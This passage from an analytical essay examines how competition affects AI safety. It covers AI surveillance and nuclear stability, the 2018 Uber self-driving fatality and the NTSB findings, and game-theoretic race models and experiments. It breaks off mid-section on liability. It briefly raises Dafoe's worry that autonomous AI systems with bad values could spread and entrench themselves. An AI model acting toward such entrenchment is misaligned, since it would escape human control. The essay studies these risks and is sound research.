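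A state that fears for its own weapons can act on much less evidence. It might build more warheads, drive its launchers faster, or use its radios less so that nobody can trace them. It might also let junior commanders decide to launch in case the capital is destroyed, or adopt launch on warning, which means firing before the incoming warheads land. Winter-Levy points out that several of these measures make an accident more likely. If a state that would have waited for a nuclear explosion decides instead to launch on warning, a false alarm can start a war, even if no other state was ever able to disarm it.

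Some precautions are also visible to the other side. Fetter and Sankaran worry that a state could watch its rival prepare to move launchers and submarines out of their bases, and see a last chance to destroy them there. This is perhaps the most realistic version of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's scenario, because the attacker would only need to watch known bases, which is much easier than searching an ocean. In a crisis, the weaker state would have to either leave its weapons where they are vulnerable or move them and risk provoking the attack it fears.

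Other precautions make both sides safer. A quieter submarine gives a rival less to gain by striking first and threatens nobody's ability to retaliate. A state can build one without any agreement, so a single actor can reduce this risk considerably. CSIS similarly suggests that the United States could build short-range interceptors that protect its missile silos but not its cities. These would not weaken China's ability to retaliate.

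There is little evidence that any state has changed its nuclear forces or alert levels because of AI. Winter-Levy, Lalwani and Pimpale all predict how governments would respond, but report no case of a government doing so. The nearest example is China, which CSIS expects to have built 350 new missile silos by the 2030s. Chinese strategists have written with growing concern about American non-nuclear weapons that could threaten their forces. But they are concerned about missiles and cyber operations in general, and experts have also attributed the silos to a desire for status or nuclear superiority. Silos would also be an odd response to better surveillance, because they are visible in commercial satellite images.

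States are investing in ways to find each other's submarines. *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, by Graham and Singer, describes a Chinese network of sensors that runs from the seabed to space. In *China's Undersea Strategy*, Horowitz (2026) told a congressional commission that China's expansion of its undersea forces is arguably the most consequential since the Cold War. This makes the first step of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's scenario more plausible, but gives little indication of whether any state has become fearful enough to change how ready its missiles are to launch.

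Better evidence may be hard to get, because alert levels are secret and AI is only one of several things that make weapons easier to find. The worry is also older than today's AI. *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li, 2007) analysed whether a proposed American radar system could follow China's missile trucks, and the Soviet Union was disguising launchers as lorries 20 years before that. If China digs more tunnels for its missiles next year, an outside observer will not be able to tell whether it would have dug them without AI.

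## The 2018 Uber crash as an accident with causes in competition

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the crash, which is documented in detail, to show how incentives can make an AI system more dangerous.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that the car had detected the pedestrian early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but that engineers had deliberately turned it off. In their account, the engineers feared that an oversensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit.

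The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, finished its investigation nine months after the essay came out. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) confirms that Uber had restricted the braking, but gives a different reason for the restriction and does not name competition as a cause.

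### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo to which Uber had added its own sensors and driving software. It was travelling just under the 45 mph speed limit on a road with street lighting. The table follows the NTSB's reconstruction from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path, or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
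| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Stationary or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
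| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; braking suppressed for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Operator takes the wheel |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Whenever its classification of her changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. It also made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber knew that people did this, because it trained its human operators to watch for them, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

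The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. It first waited one second, without alerting the operator, in case the emergency was a false alarm or the operator took over. It then braked as hard as those limits allowed only if doing so would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently, even if harder braking would have made the crash less severe.

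The essay is roughly right that engineers had turned off emergency braking, but Uber's software recognised the danger too late for its own braking to prevent the crash. If the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within the software's limits, it would have slowed by about 8 mph and hit Herzberg at about 35 mph. An engineer quoted in the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn’t Set to Stop* estimated that harder braking could have slowed the car to 24 mph, which would have given her a better chance of surviving.

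Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might well have prevented the crash. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, and its system avoided her in 17 of them, because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo stood to benefit from this result, and its simulation assumed perfect sensors. But the British organisation Thatcham Research reconstructed the crash on a track with a dummy, and the same model of car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

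Uber had set up the car so that Volvo's system switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies told the NTSB that the two systems were incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands.

That left the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, to watch the road and take over in an emergency. She was streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving, including from six seconds before impact until about one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash.

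### Causes that the investigation established

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the car as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had assessed risks poorly, supervised its operators ineffectively, and done too little about automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It attributed all three failings to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

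The unit had over 1,000 employees but no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager responsible only for safety. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test a self-driving car or to explain how they would keep people safe.

Bruce Landsberg, the agency's vice-chairman, wrote in a separate statement that the death "was not an accident", because accidents are unforeseeable and this crash was predictable. He used the word in the sense that worried Krueger. The crash was only partly an accident in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense. Nobody intended the software to mistake a woman for a vehicle, but the engineers had designed the weak braking that followed.

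### Evidence of career and market pressure

The best evidence that Uber traded safety for progress is its decision to stop using a second operator in its test cars. Until autumn 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record how the car performed. Uber then gave both jobs to one person and told the NTSB that this allowed it to put more cars on the road. The NTSB concluded that the change removed a safeguard, since a second person might have noticed the hazard or reminded the first to pay attention.

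In *Uber employees were reportedly panicking*, Matousek summarises a New York Times report that links Uber's move from two people in each test car to one with a hurry to launch a commercial service. Some employees warned managers that a lone operator could lose concentration. Uber's total test mileage rose from one million miles in September 2017 to over three million by the time of the crash. The company replied that the second person's job had been to collect feedback, not to keep the car safe.

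The motive for restricting the brakes is less clear. Business Insider reported in November 2018, from internal documents and interviews with seven current and former employees, that the unit's leaders feared Khosrowshahi would close it and planned to impress him with a demonstration ride. Directors earned around $1 million a year, and some employees got bonuses for reaching milestones quickly. In November 2017, a product document set a target of at most one "bad experience" per ride for a year-end demonstration. Two days later, several engineers said by email that they were turning off hard braking and swerving.

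The timing suggests that the aim may have been a smoother ride, since a car that brakes for fewer things gives one. But the engineers gave safety as the reason in their email, because a sudden manoeuvre could cause a crash if the operator did not take over and other drivers were not paying attention. Uber likewise told the NTSB that it was worried about extreme manoeuvres in response to false alarms. Its records give this concern some support, since 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode involved another vehicle hitting the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed a sudden stop.

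The engineers may have restricted the brakes both because false alarms are dangerous and because they are embarrassing. Business Insider wrote only that the decision "may have been motivated, at least in part, to please the boss". It described pressure to catch up with competitors, but did not report that any engineer restricted the brakes for fear of looking worse than them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore stated as fact a motive that neither investigation established.

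Poor communication between teams is another possible, less deliberate explanation. One engineer told Business Insider that teams often did not know when another team had disabled a feature, so nobody saw how unsafe the whole system had become. Khosrowshahi and the head of the unit, Eric Meyhofer, disputed the article at a staff meeting, but Khosrowshahi admitted there that "we have screwed up", according to Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'*.

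Uber was far behind its rivals. According to Matousek, its cars were struggling to average 13 miles between interventions by the operator. In California in 2017, Alphabet's Waymo reported over 5,500 miles and General Motors 1,200. But Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, faced the same competition and used two operators per car (Fortune, 2019), so competition did not force companies to drop the second operator. Uber may have been more tempted to do so because it was behind, but a company with no rivals would also have liked to test twice as many cars with the same staff, and its managers would still have wanted to keep their jobs.

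The evidence does not show that rivalry caused the crash. The pressure inside Uber is better documented, though largely through accounts from employees who were unhappy with their managers. The NTSB's silence about competition is only weak evidence that rivalry played no part, because its investigation concentrated on how Uber managed risk and not on why its managers were in a hurry.

### Three remedies for the same crash

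Better detection would very probably have saved Herzberg. Uber simulated the crash with its software from September 2018, which recognised her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. However, Uber ran this test itself, knowing what the earlier software had missed. The improved software might not have handled the next unfamiliar obstacle, and a lone, unsupervised operator would still have provided little backup.

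Vasquez already faced the threat of punishment before the crash, because Uber treated using a phone at the wheel as grounds for dismissal. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators doing so, dismissed nine and retrained the others. But it usually checked the recordings only after someone had reported a possible violation, and nobody had ever reported Vasquez, who had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. A harsher penalty would have done little to prevent the crash while the chance of getting caught was so low. After the crash, Uber installed cameras that sound a chime when an operator looks away for several seconds, a safeguard that doesn't depend on fear of punishment.

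Under less pressure to show progress, Uber might have kept the second operator, tested more in simulation, or solved the conflict between its radars and Volvo's system, which it did within nine months of the crash by changing its radars' frequency. Each of these steps would also have reduced the risk in many other situations. But a company with the same poor safety culture might have taken none of them, even under less pressure. Reducing the pressure would therefore have been the least certain way to prevent this death, though perhaps the best way to make the whole programme safer.

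A single person could also have prevented the crash. Five days before it, Robbie Miller, a manager in the unit, warned its top executives that the software was dangerous and the backup drivers poorly trained, according to Efrati's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster*. An executive who grounded the cars that week would have saved Herzberg's life. So by the changed-agent test, the essay's main example of structural causes is a risk that one actor could have greatly reduced.

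### The operator, the company and the rules

Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, and in 2019 prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. In 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Only Vasquez, the last person in the causal chain, received a criminal penalty, although the NTSB had also found failings at Uber and in the state government.

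Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission a week later. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it used two operators per car and kept to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It also left Volvo's emergency braking on, set up a separate safety department and allowed any employee to request a halt to testing. Efrati reported in *Infighting, ‘Busywork,’ Missed Warnings* that by 2020 Uber's self-driving unit had spent $2.5 billion and was still far from having a reliable car. Uber sold the unit to a competitor, Aurora, at the end of that year.

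The rules changed unevenly after the crash. Pennsylvania issued guidance in July 2018 that drew on it. Companies that wanted to test above 25 mph had to use a second operator or give a lone operator enhanced training. Applying for a permit was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state did so. Arizona had changed nothing by November 2019, so another company could still test there exactly as Uber had. The NTSB asked the federal road safety regulator to make companies submit safety assessments and to evaluate them. Only 16 companies had submitted one voluntarily by then, while 62 held permits to test in California alone. In 2021 the regulator ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. These reports provide information about harm, but the order does not require a safety plan before testing.

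### Competing on safety

Uber now sells rides in the cars of its former rival, Waymo. Uber's CEO, Khosrowshahi, said in April 2025 that self-driving cars must be around ten times safer than human drivers for people to trust them (Jones, 2025, *Uber CEO*). Waymo publishes its driverless cars' crash rates next to estimates for human drivers to win over passengers and officials. When a company promotes its service on safety, a serious crash makes that service harder to sell.

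In 2018, self-driving car companies compared themselves mainly by miles driven without human intervention. A company can improve that figure by making its software better or by discouraging operators from taking over. Business Insider reports that Uber's own safety review found "perverse incentives" in how its self-driving unit had measured progress. Crash rates are harder to improve without preventing crashes, though a company still chooses which human drivers to compare its cars with and has more reason to publish good results than bad ones.

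Competition of this kind also requires a great deal of driving. Americans have a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet as safe as human drivers would have had only about a 3% or 4% chance of a death in Uber's three million test miles. A company just starting to test therefore cannot prove its safety by counting deaths. It has to offer other evidence, such as how often its operators take their eyes off the road.

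## When rivalry makes developers cut safety

A self-driving car company can win passengers by having fewer crashes than its competitors, so rivalry gives it a reason to take care. Zwetsloot and Dafoe worried about races with a safety–performance trade-off, in which taking care puts a developer at a disadvantage. For example, a developer that does more testing finishes later and may lose to a rival that did less. How tempted developers are to cut safety depends on how much speed improves their chances of winning.

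### Two developers and one prize

Suppose two developers are racing to build a new kind of AI. The first to finish wins a prize worth 100, but if there is a disaster, nobody gets the prize and each developer loses 50. Each can work carefully or fast. The chance of a disaster is 5% if both are careful, 12% if one is fast, and 20% if both are fast. If both make the same choice, they are equally likely to win.

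If both developers are careful, each can expect 0.95 × 50 − 0.05 × 50, or 45. If both are fast, each can expect 0.80 × 50 − 0.20 × 50, or 30. If only one is fast, suppose it wins 80% of the time. It can then expect 0.88 × 80 − 0.12 × 50, or 64.4, and its careful rival can expect 0.88 × 20 − 0.12 × 50, or 11.6. The table gives A's payoff first.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 45, 45 | 11.6, 64.4 |
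| **A is fast** | 64.4, 11.6 | 30, 30 |

A and B each do better by going fast, whatever the other does. Both therefore go fast and get 30 each instead of 45, much like the two farmers who sprayed.

If one developer is fast and the other careful, and the fast one wins only 55% of the time, the fast one can expect 42.4 and the careful one 33.6. A then does better by being careful whatever B does, getting 45 instead of 42.4 if B is careful and 33.6 instead of 30 if B is fast. The same holds for B, so both stay careful. Only the reward for speed has changed from the earlier case, while the prize, the dangers and the loss from a disaster are the same. Being fast becomes tempting when it raises the chance of winning to about 58%.

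### The 2013 model

The formal study of AI races began with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In its model, any number of teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

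A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, a team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster, and if *e* is 0, it doesn't mind who wins. The maximum capability, *μ*, sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When *μ* is small, the teams are about equally capable, and a slight cut in safety can decide the race.

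In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose *n* teams have all chosen the same safety level *s* and one of them lowers its own by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of *ε*, so its expected loss is *ε*/*n*. The teams have no reason to cut safety further once the gain equals this loss, which happens when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If this formula gives more than 1, they take full precautions.

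Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows only its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. With *μ* set at 2, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
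| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both increase the danger here. More surprisingly, information about capabilities does too. When all capabilities are public, the most capable team can see how close its nearest rival is. If its lead is 0.1 and enmity is 1, it chooses a safety level of only 0.1, because at any higher level the second team would gain by taking enough risk to overtake it. The chance of a disaster is then 90%. A team that doesn't know how it compares with its rivals can't tell whether cutting safety would help it win.

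Adding teams can lower the risk. If *μ* is 5, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1% with five. In that version, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

AI companies today are somewhere between the second and third columns. They can test each other's released models but not the ones their rivals are still using internally. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes this limit in its own model, where others can see a company's internal capabilities only after a delay.

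### Deciding when to stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that decide at every moment whether to keep developing their technology, whereas the teams in the 2013 model choose only once. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk depends on how advanced the leading firm is. A firm that stops can keep selling what it has already built, but it can't restart development.

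A firm should keep developing as long as the percentage gain in its profits is greater than the risk of losing them all. Suppose another month of development would permanently raise its profits by 3% if its rival stood still. The extra month is worthwhile if the risk of disaster is 2%, but not if it is 4%.

Rivalry makes better technology more profitable for a firm because some of the extra profit comes from the rival's customers. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, firms that always split the market equally stop improving their technology when the hazard rate (the rate at which disasters strike) reaches 0.3. If better technology also wins market share, they may continue until the hazard rate reaches 0.8.

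When the risk is low, each firm wants to continue whatever the other does, as Anil wanted to spray. When the risk is high, each wants to stop if the other stops too, like Rousseau's stag hunters, who will cooperate if they trust each other. Fudenberg and Koh see signs of this stag hunt in what company leaders have said. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. These statements are weak evidence of what either company would do, because the two men gave up nothing by making them.

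In the model, if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that the other is rational, neither continues past the point where it would want to stop if its rival had stopped too. A firm that stops there can count on its rival to see this and stop as well. This helps explain why stopping together could be hard without those conditions, even for firms that both want it.

If news that one firm has stopped travels slowly, that firm falls behind while the danger continues. Both firms may keep going until disaster strikes if the delay is long enough, or if each strongly suspects that the other will never stop. When trust is moderate, faster news can even make matters worse for a time, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first, so both may wait.

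This is consistent with the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that information is dangerous, because the information in each case is about something different. A developer has a reason to hurry when it learns that its rival is close behind, and less reason when it learns that the rival has stopped.

### The number of firms

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that must divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Artificial general intelligence then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

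They also find that when there are more than a certain number of firms, each keeps racing even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value. In another invented example, the prize is still 100, but every developer would lose 300 in a disaster, which has a 30% chance of happening whoever finishes first. Finishing first is then worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300, or −20. If a rival finishes first, the developer faces the same danger with no prize, which is worth −90. Every developer would prefer that nobody built the AI, but if somebody is going to, each would rather be the one who does. Dziuda wrote in an article from the University of Chicago's policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

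The argument depends on a single firm's withdrawal making little difference. With ten equally matched developers, each has a 10% chance of winning, so staying in the race adds 0.1 × 0.7 × 100 = 7 to a developer's expected payoff. Leaving is better if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than about 2.3 percentage points. A developer that considers whether its own withdrawal would do this is applying the changed-agent test to itself. With one rival, its withdrawal might well lower the risk enough, but with nine it probably would not.

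In this model, giving every firm more resources always speeds up the race, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. If there are few, they use enough of the extra resources for safety to reduce the risk, but if there are many, the risk goes up. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues thus give a reason to doubt that limiting developers' computing power would always make AI safer.

### Safety that customers pay for

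These models mostly assume that safety slows a developer down and brings it no customers. When Dafoe wrote in 2020 that a high-stakes race would make developers cut corners, a reader objected that competition often has the opposite effect. Buyers of cars and baby products will pay more for safety, and companies advertise it. The reader argued that when competition does reduce safety, it is typically because customers think the improvement is too small to be worth the price. Ford once offered seat belts as a $27 option, and only 2% of its buyers took it.

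The reader still expected competition to make AI less safe, but blamed externalities, because an unsafe AI endangers people who neither built nor bought it. The reader thought AI safety would not be a big problem if an unsafe AI could kill only its developers and their customers.

Companies may also take care to protect their industry's reputation. One expert in the Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* said that developers want to avoid an AI version of Three Mile Island because of the backlash it would cause. Another, however, expected firms to release models even when they knew serious harm was probable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* holds that competition doesn't always reduce safety, since liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliability can change the outcome.

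Dafoe replied that he had not meant the safety customers look for in a product. Competition will encourage safety that helps a company win, but safety that gives no company an advantage suffers. For example, an AI agent that deletes its users' files will lose customers, so its developer has a good reason to fix it. Those customers gain much less from a safeguard that stops a stranger from using the same model to attack a hospital.

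He also defined competitive pressure more exactly, as the slope of the line that relates a competitor's effort to its chance of winning, with its rivals' effort held fixed. The line is flat if the winner is chosen more or less by lottery, or if a competitor is so far ahead or behind that its effort makes no difference. It can be very steep when competitors are level. In the example of the two developers, going fast added 30 percentage points to the chance of winning in the first version and 5 in the second.

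A large lead should make a developer more careful. Suppose one of two developers has a 95% chance of winning if both are careful. Going fast can add at most 5 points to that chance but more than doubles the chance of a disaster, so the leader is better off staying careful. Its rival has much less to lose, and will go fast if doing so raises its chance of winning from 5% to more than about 9.4%. That is a gain of 4.4 points, whereas evenly matched developers need a gain of 8 points. A developer that is behind but could still catch up may be more reckless than one in a close race.

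Dafoe has continued to study what makes races more or less dangerous. In *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), he, Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager modelled two states and asked how much their willingness to cut corners depends on how sharply safety trades off against performance and on their positions in the race.

Dafoe accepted that externalities can make a race much worse, but said that competitors may sacrifice safety even if they endanger only themselves. To see this in the two-developer example, suppose a disaster harms only the winner, who loses the prize and a further 50. The chance of disaster is 5% if the winner was careful and 20% if it was fast. Winning is then worth 92.5 to a careful developer and 70 to a fast one, but a fast developer with a careful rival still wins 80% of the time.

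If its rival is careful, a developer can expect a payoff of 56 by going fast and about 46 by being careful. If its rival goes fast, it can expect 35 by going fast and 18.5 by being careful. So both go fast and can expect 35 each, about 11 less than if both had been careful, even though nobody outside the race is in danger.

There is an externality even in this case, as Dafoe noted, because anything that improves one competitor's chances reduces another's. In the original example, a developer that goes fast while its rival stays careful lowers the rival's expected payoff by 33.4. Of this, 7 comes from the greater danger of a disaster and 26.4 from the rival's smaller chance of winning. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the same two effects in a more detailed model.

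Externalities are the main reason for the public to worry, since a race that endangered only the racers would be a much smaller problem. But Dafoe's slope, not the size of the externality, explains why the same company might take less care after a competitor catches up with it.

### Privacy, equality and other values

Dafoe thinks safety is only one of the things competitors may give up. Competition gives people a reason to sacrifice any value that conflicts with winning. He called this process value erosion, and suggested that global economic competition might already be eroding privacy, relative equality and markets free of monopoly.

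Competition can erode values without anyone changing their mind. As Dafoe describes it, greater competitive pressure drives some competitors out, while the rest put more into winning and less into everything else. For example, ten insurers might use AI to decide claims, with three of them also having a person check every refusal. If the checks make their policies 5% more expensive and customers buy the cheapest policy, those three will shrink or close until no insurer has a person check refusals, even though none of them decided to stop.

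Dafoe fears that, in the long term, the countries, companies or autonomous AI systems that spread most successfully will have bad values, and that these values will become permanent. Bostrom, who helped create the 2013 model, explored a similar idea in 2004.

The reader who objected to Dafoe's claim about safety also doubted his examples, and blamed the loss of privacy mostly on governments and on consumers who willingly traded their data for better or cheaper services, not on competition. This seems a fair criticism of the privacy example, but it leaves the general argument intact. Each case needs its own evidence that protecting the value puts a company at a disadvantage. For example, if enough customers would pay 5% more for an insurer that checks its refusals, competition would preserve the checks.

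### An experiment with a simulated race

Economists have run many experiments on contests. Participants often take more risk when this improves their position relative to others, or when the winner takes most of the reward. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) designed a contest to resemble an AI race.

People recruited online played in pairs, each as a technology company. Each round, players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Each player earned 1 point for the round if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so races averaged nine rounds. The player who was ahead at the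 end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared them.

A player who chose Unsafe and then won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's choices that were Unsafe multiplied by a maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The table shows what these rules imply for a nine-round race and how often people actually chose Unsafe from the second round on.

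| Maximum risk | Points each if both always choose Safe | Points each if both always choose Unsafe | Points for one Unsafe choice against a rival who is always Safe | Observed share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 | 56% |

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people. Their main regressions used 2,888 decisions by 338 of them; the others were excluded mainly because they ran out of time or failed a comprehension test. Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions: that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that their attitudes to risk would affect how often they chose it. The data supported neither prediction. In a separate task, participants picked one of six gambles, and their choice did not predict how they played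 the race.

The rules may partly explain why the two higher risk levels produced the same behaviour. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, a single Unsafe choice in nine rounds carries only a 10% chance of a setback and can turn a tie into a win. The slope Dafoe described is extremely steep at that point. People chose Unsafe somewhat more often in the 10% group. The researchers added this group later, after seeing that participants were not behaving as their first model had predicted. In that group, two players who always chose Unsafe would do slightly better than two who always chose Safe, so players had little reason to choose Safe.

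Since the registered predictions had failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people tended to copy their rivals. With a player's own last move and position in the race held constant, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 70%. But the corresponding effect was less than half as large, and narrowly missed statistical significance, in the type of analysis they had registered in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless overall than others.

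The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect was statistically significant in only one of the four main regressions that included race position, and only after rounds in which both players had chosen Safe. After those rounds, being one step further behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival had chosen Safe, the estimated effect was reversed, with players who were further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

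Patterns found this way need confirming in a new experiment. Fernández Domingos and Han also acknowledge that the regressions can't show that one Unsafe choice caused the next, because a player's move also depends on everything that happened earlier in the race.

The experiment is weak evidence of how companies would behave. Its participants were individuals making quick decisions for a few pounds, with no engineers, customers or regulators to answer to. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment left out the harm to others that the reader of Dafoe's essay considered decisive. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), leading language models played the same game and behaved in more extreme ways than people do, so replacing the people with AI models would not make the experiment more realistic.

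The experiment also cannot show what would happen without competition, because every participant had a rival and played for the same prize. Only the maximum risk differed between groups. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend policies that reduce competitive pressure, but they did not vary that pressure. They could have tested the recommendation by having some participants develop the technology alone, or by splitting the 100 points equally regardless of who was ahead. If those participants had chosen Safe much more often, that would have been good evidence that rivalry was responsible for the unsafe choices.

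### Evidence from real companies

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), reviews the research on AI risk with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. It lists competition as one of the market failures that can lead companies to do less about risks than would be best for society. Much as in the models, a company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious competitor.

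Bengio and colleagues write that firms which invest heavily in reducing risk "may face competitive disadvantages", but they do not estimate how large these disadvantages are or how often they have led a company to cut safety. They note that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but find only limited evidence on how well these work in the long term. They add that countries may face the same trade-off between safety and competitiveness if they believe that others are taking fewer precautions.

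Better evidence is lacking partly because developers often do not publish what they know. According to Bengio and colleagues, this includes the safety problems they found during development and their models' results in internal tests. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* confirmed that competitive pressure exists, but did not show which tests or safeguards had been cut because of it. Managers can also be in a hurry for reasons that have little to do with rivals, as with Uber's test cars.

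Researchers could learn more by comparing how long companies test their models when a competitor has just announced a release with how long they test when none has. They would need to know when each round of testing began and ended, and what the company had planned.

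## Policies that change incentives among competing companies

Governments can change how much a company gains by cutting safety, even without good data on how often rivalry makes companies do so. Zwetsloot and Dafoe noted that countries usually do this at home through legislatures, agencies and courts, which write regulations and define legal liability. All the competitors know these rules and accept them, if grudgingly. They wrote that more and better engineers might have helped Uber, but that reducing the risk also required changing the pressures on those engineers.

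They thought the biggest practical obstacle was regulators' lack of resources and competence. Arizona, for example, let Uber test its cars without asking how the company would keep people safe. AI developers may be even harder to supervise. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had unusually good access to Anthropic when it studied how far AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. A government agency with less access and fewer specialists than METR would know less about how far AI was speeding up a company's research.

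Zwetsloot and Dafoe also wanted more social scientists and historians to work on AI policy, because they study how wars, segregation and climate change can come about without anyone necessarily wanting them. People who worried about misuse were drawing on biotechnology, and those who worried about accidents were drawing on machine learning. But few social scientists outside economics, and few historians, had paid attention to AI, so governments would have trouble finding such advisers. Much of the recent theory on AI races is by economists.

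### Liability for disasters

The two-developer example shows how large an incentive may have to be. In the version where a fast developer beats a careful one 80% of the time, the prize is 100 and each developer loses 50 in a disaster. Suppose a new liability law raises this loss to *L* for both, whichever one caused the disaster.

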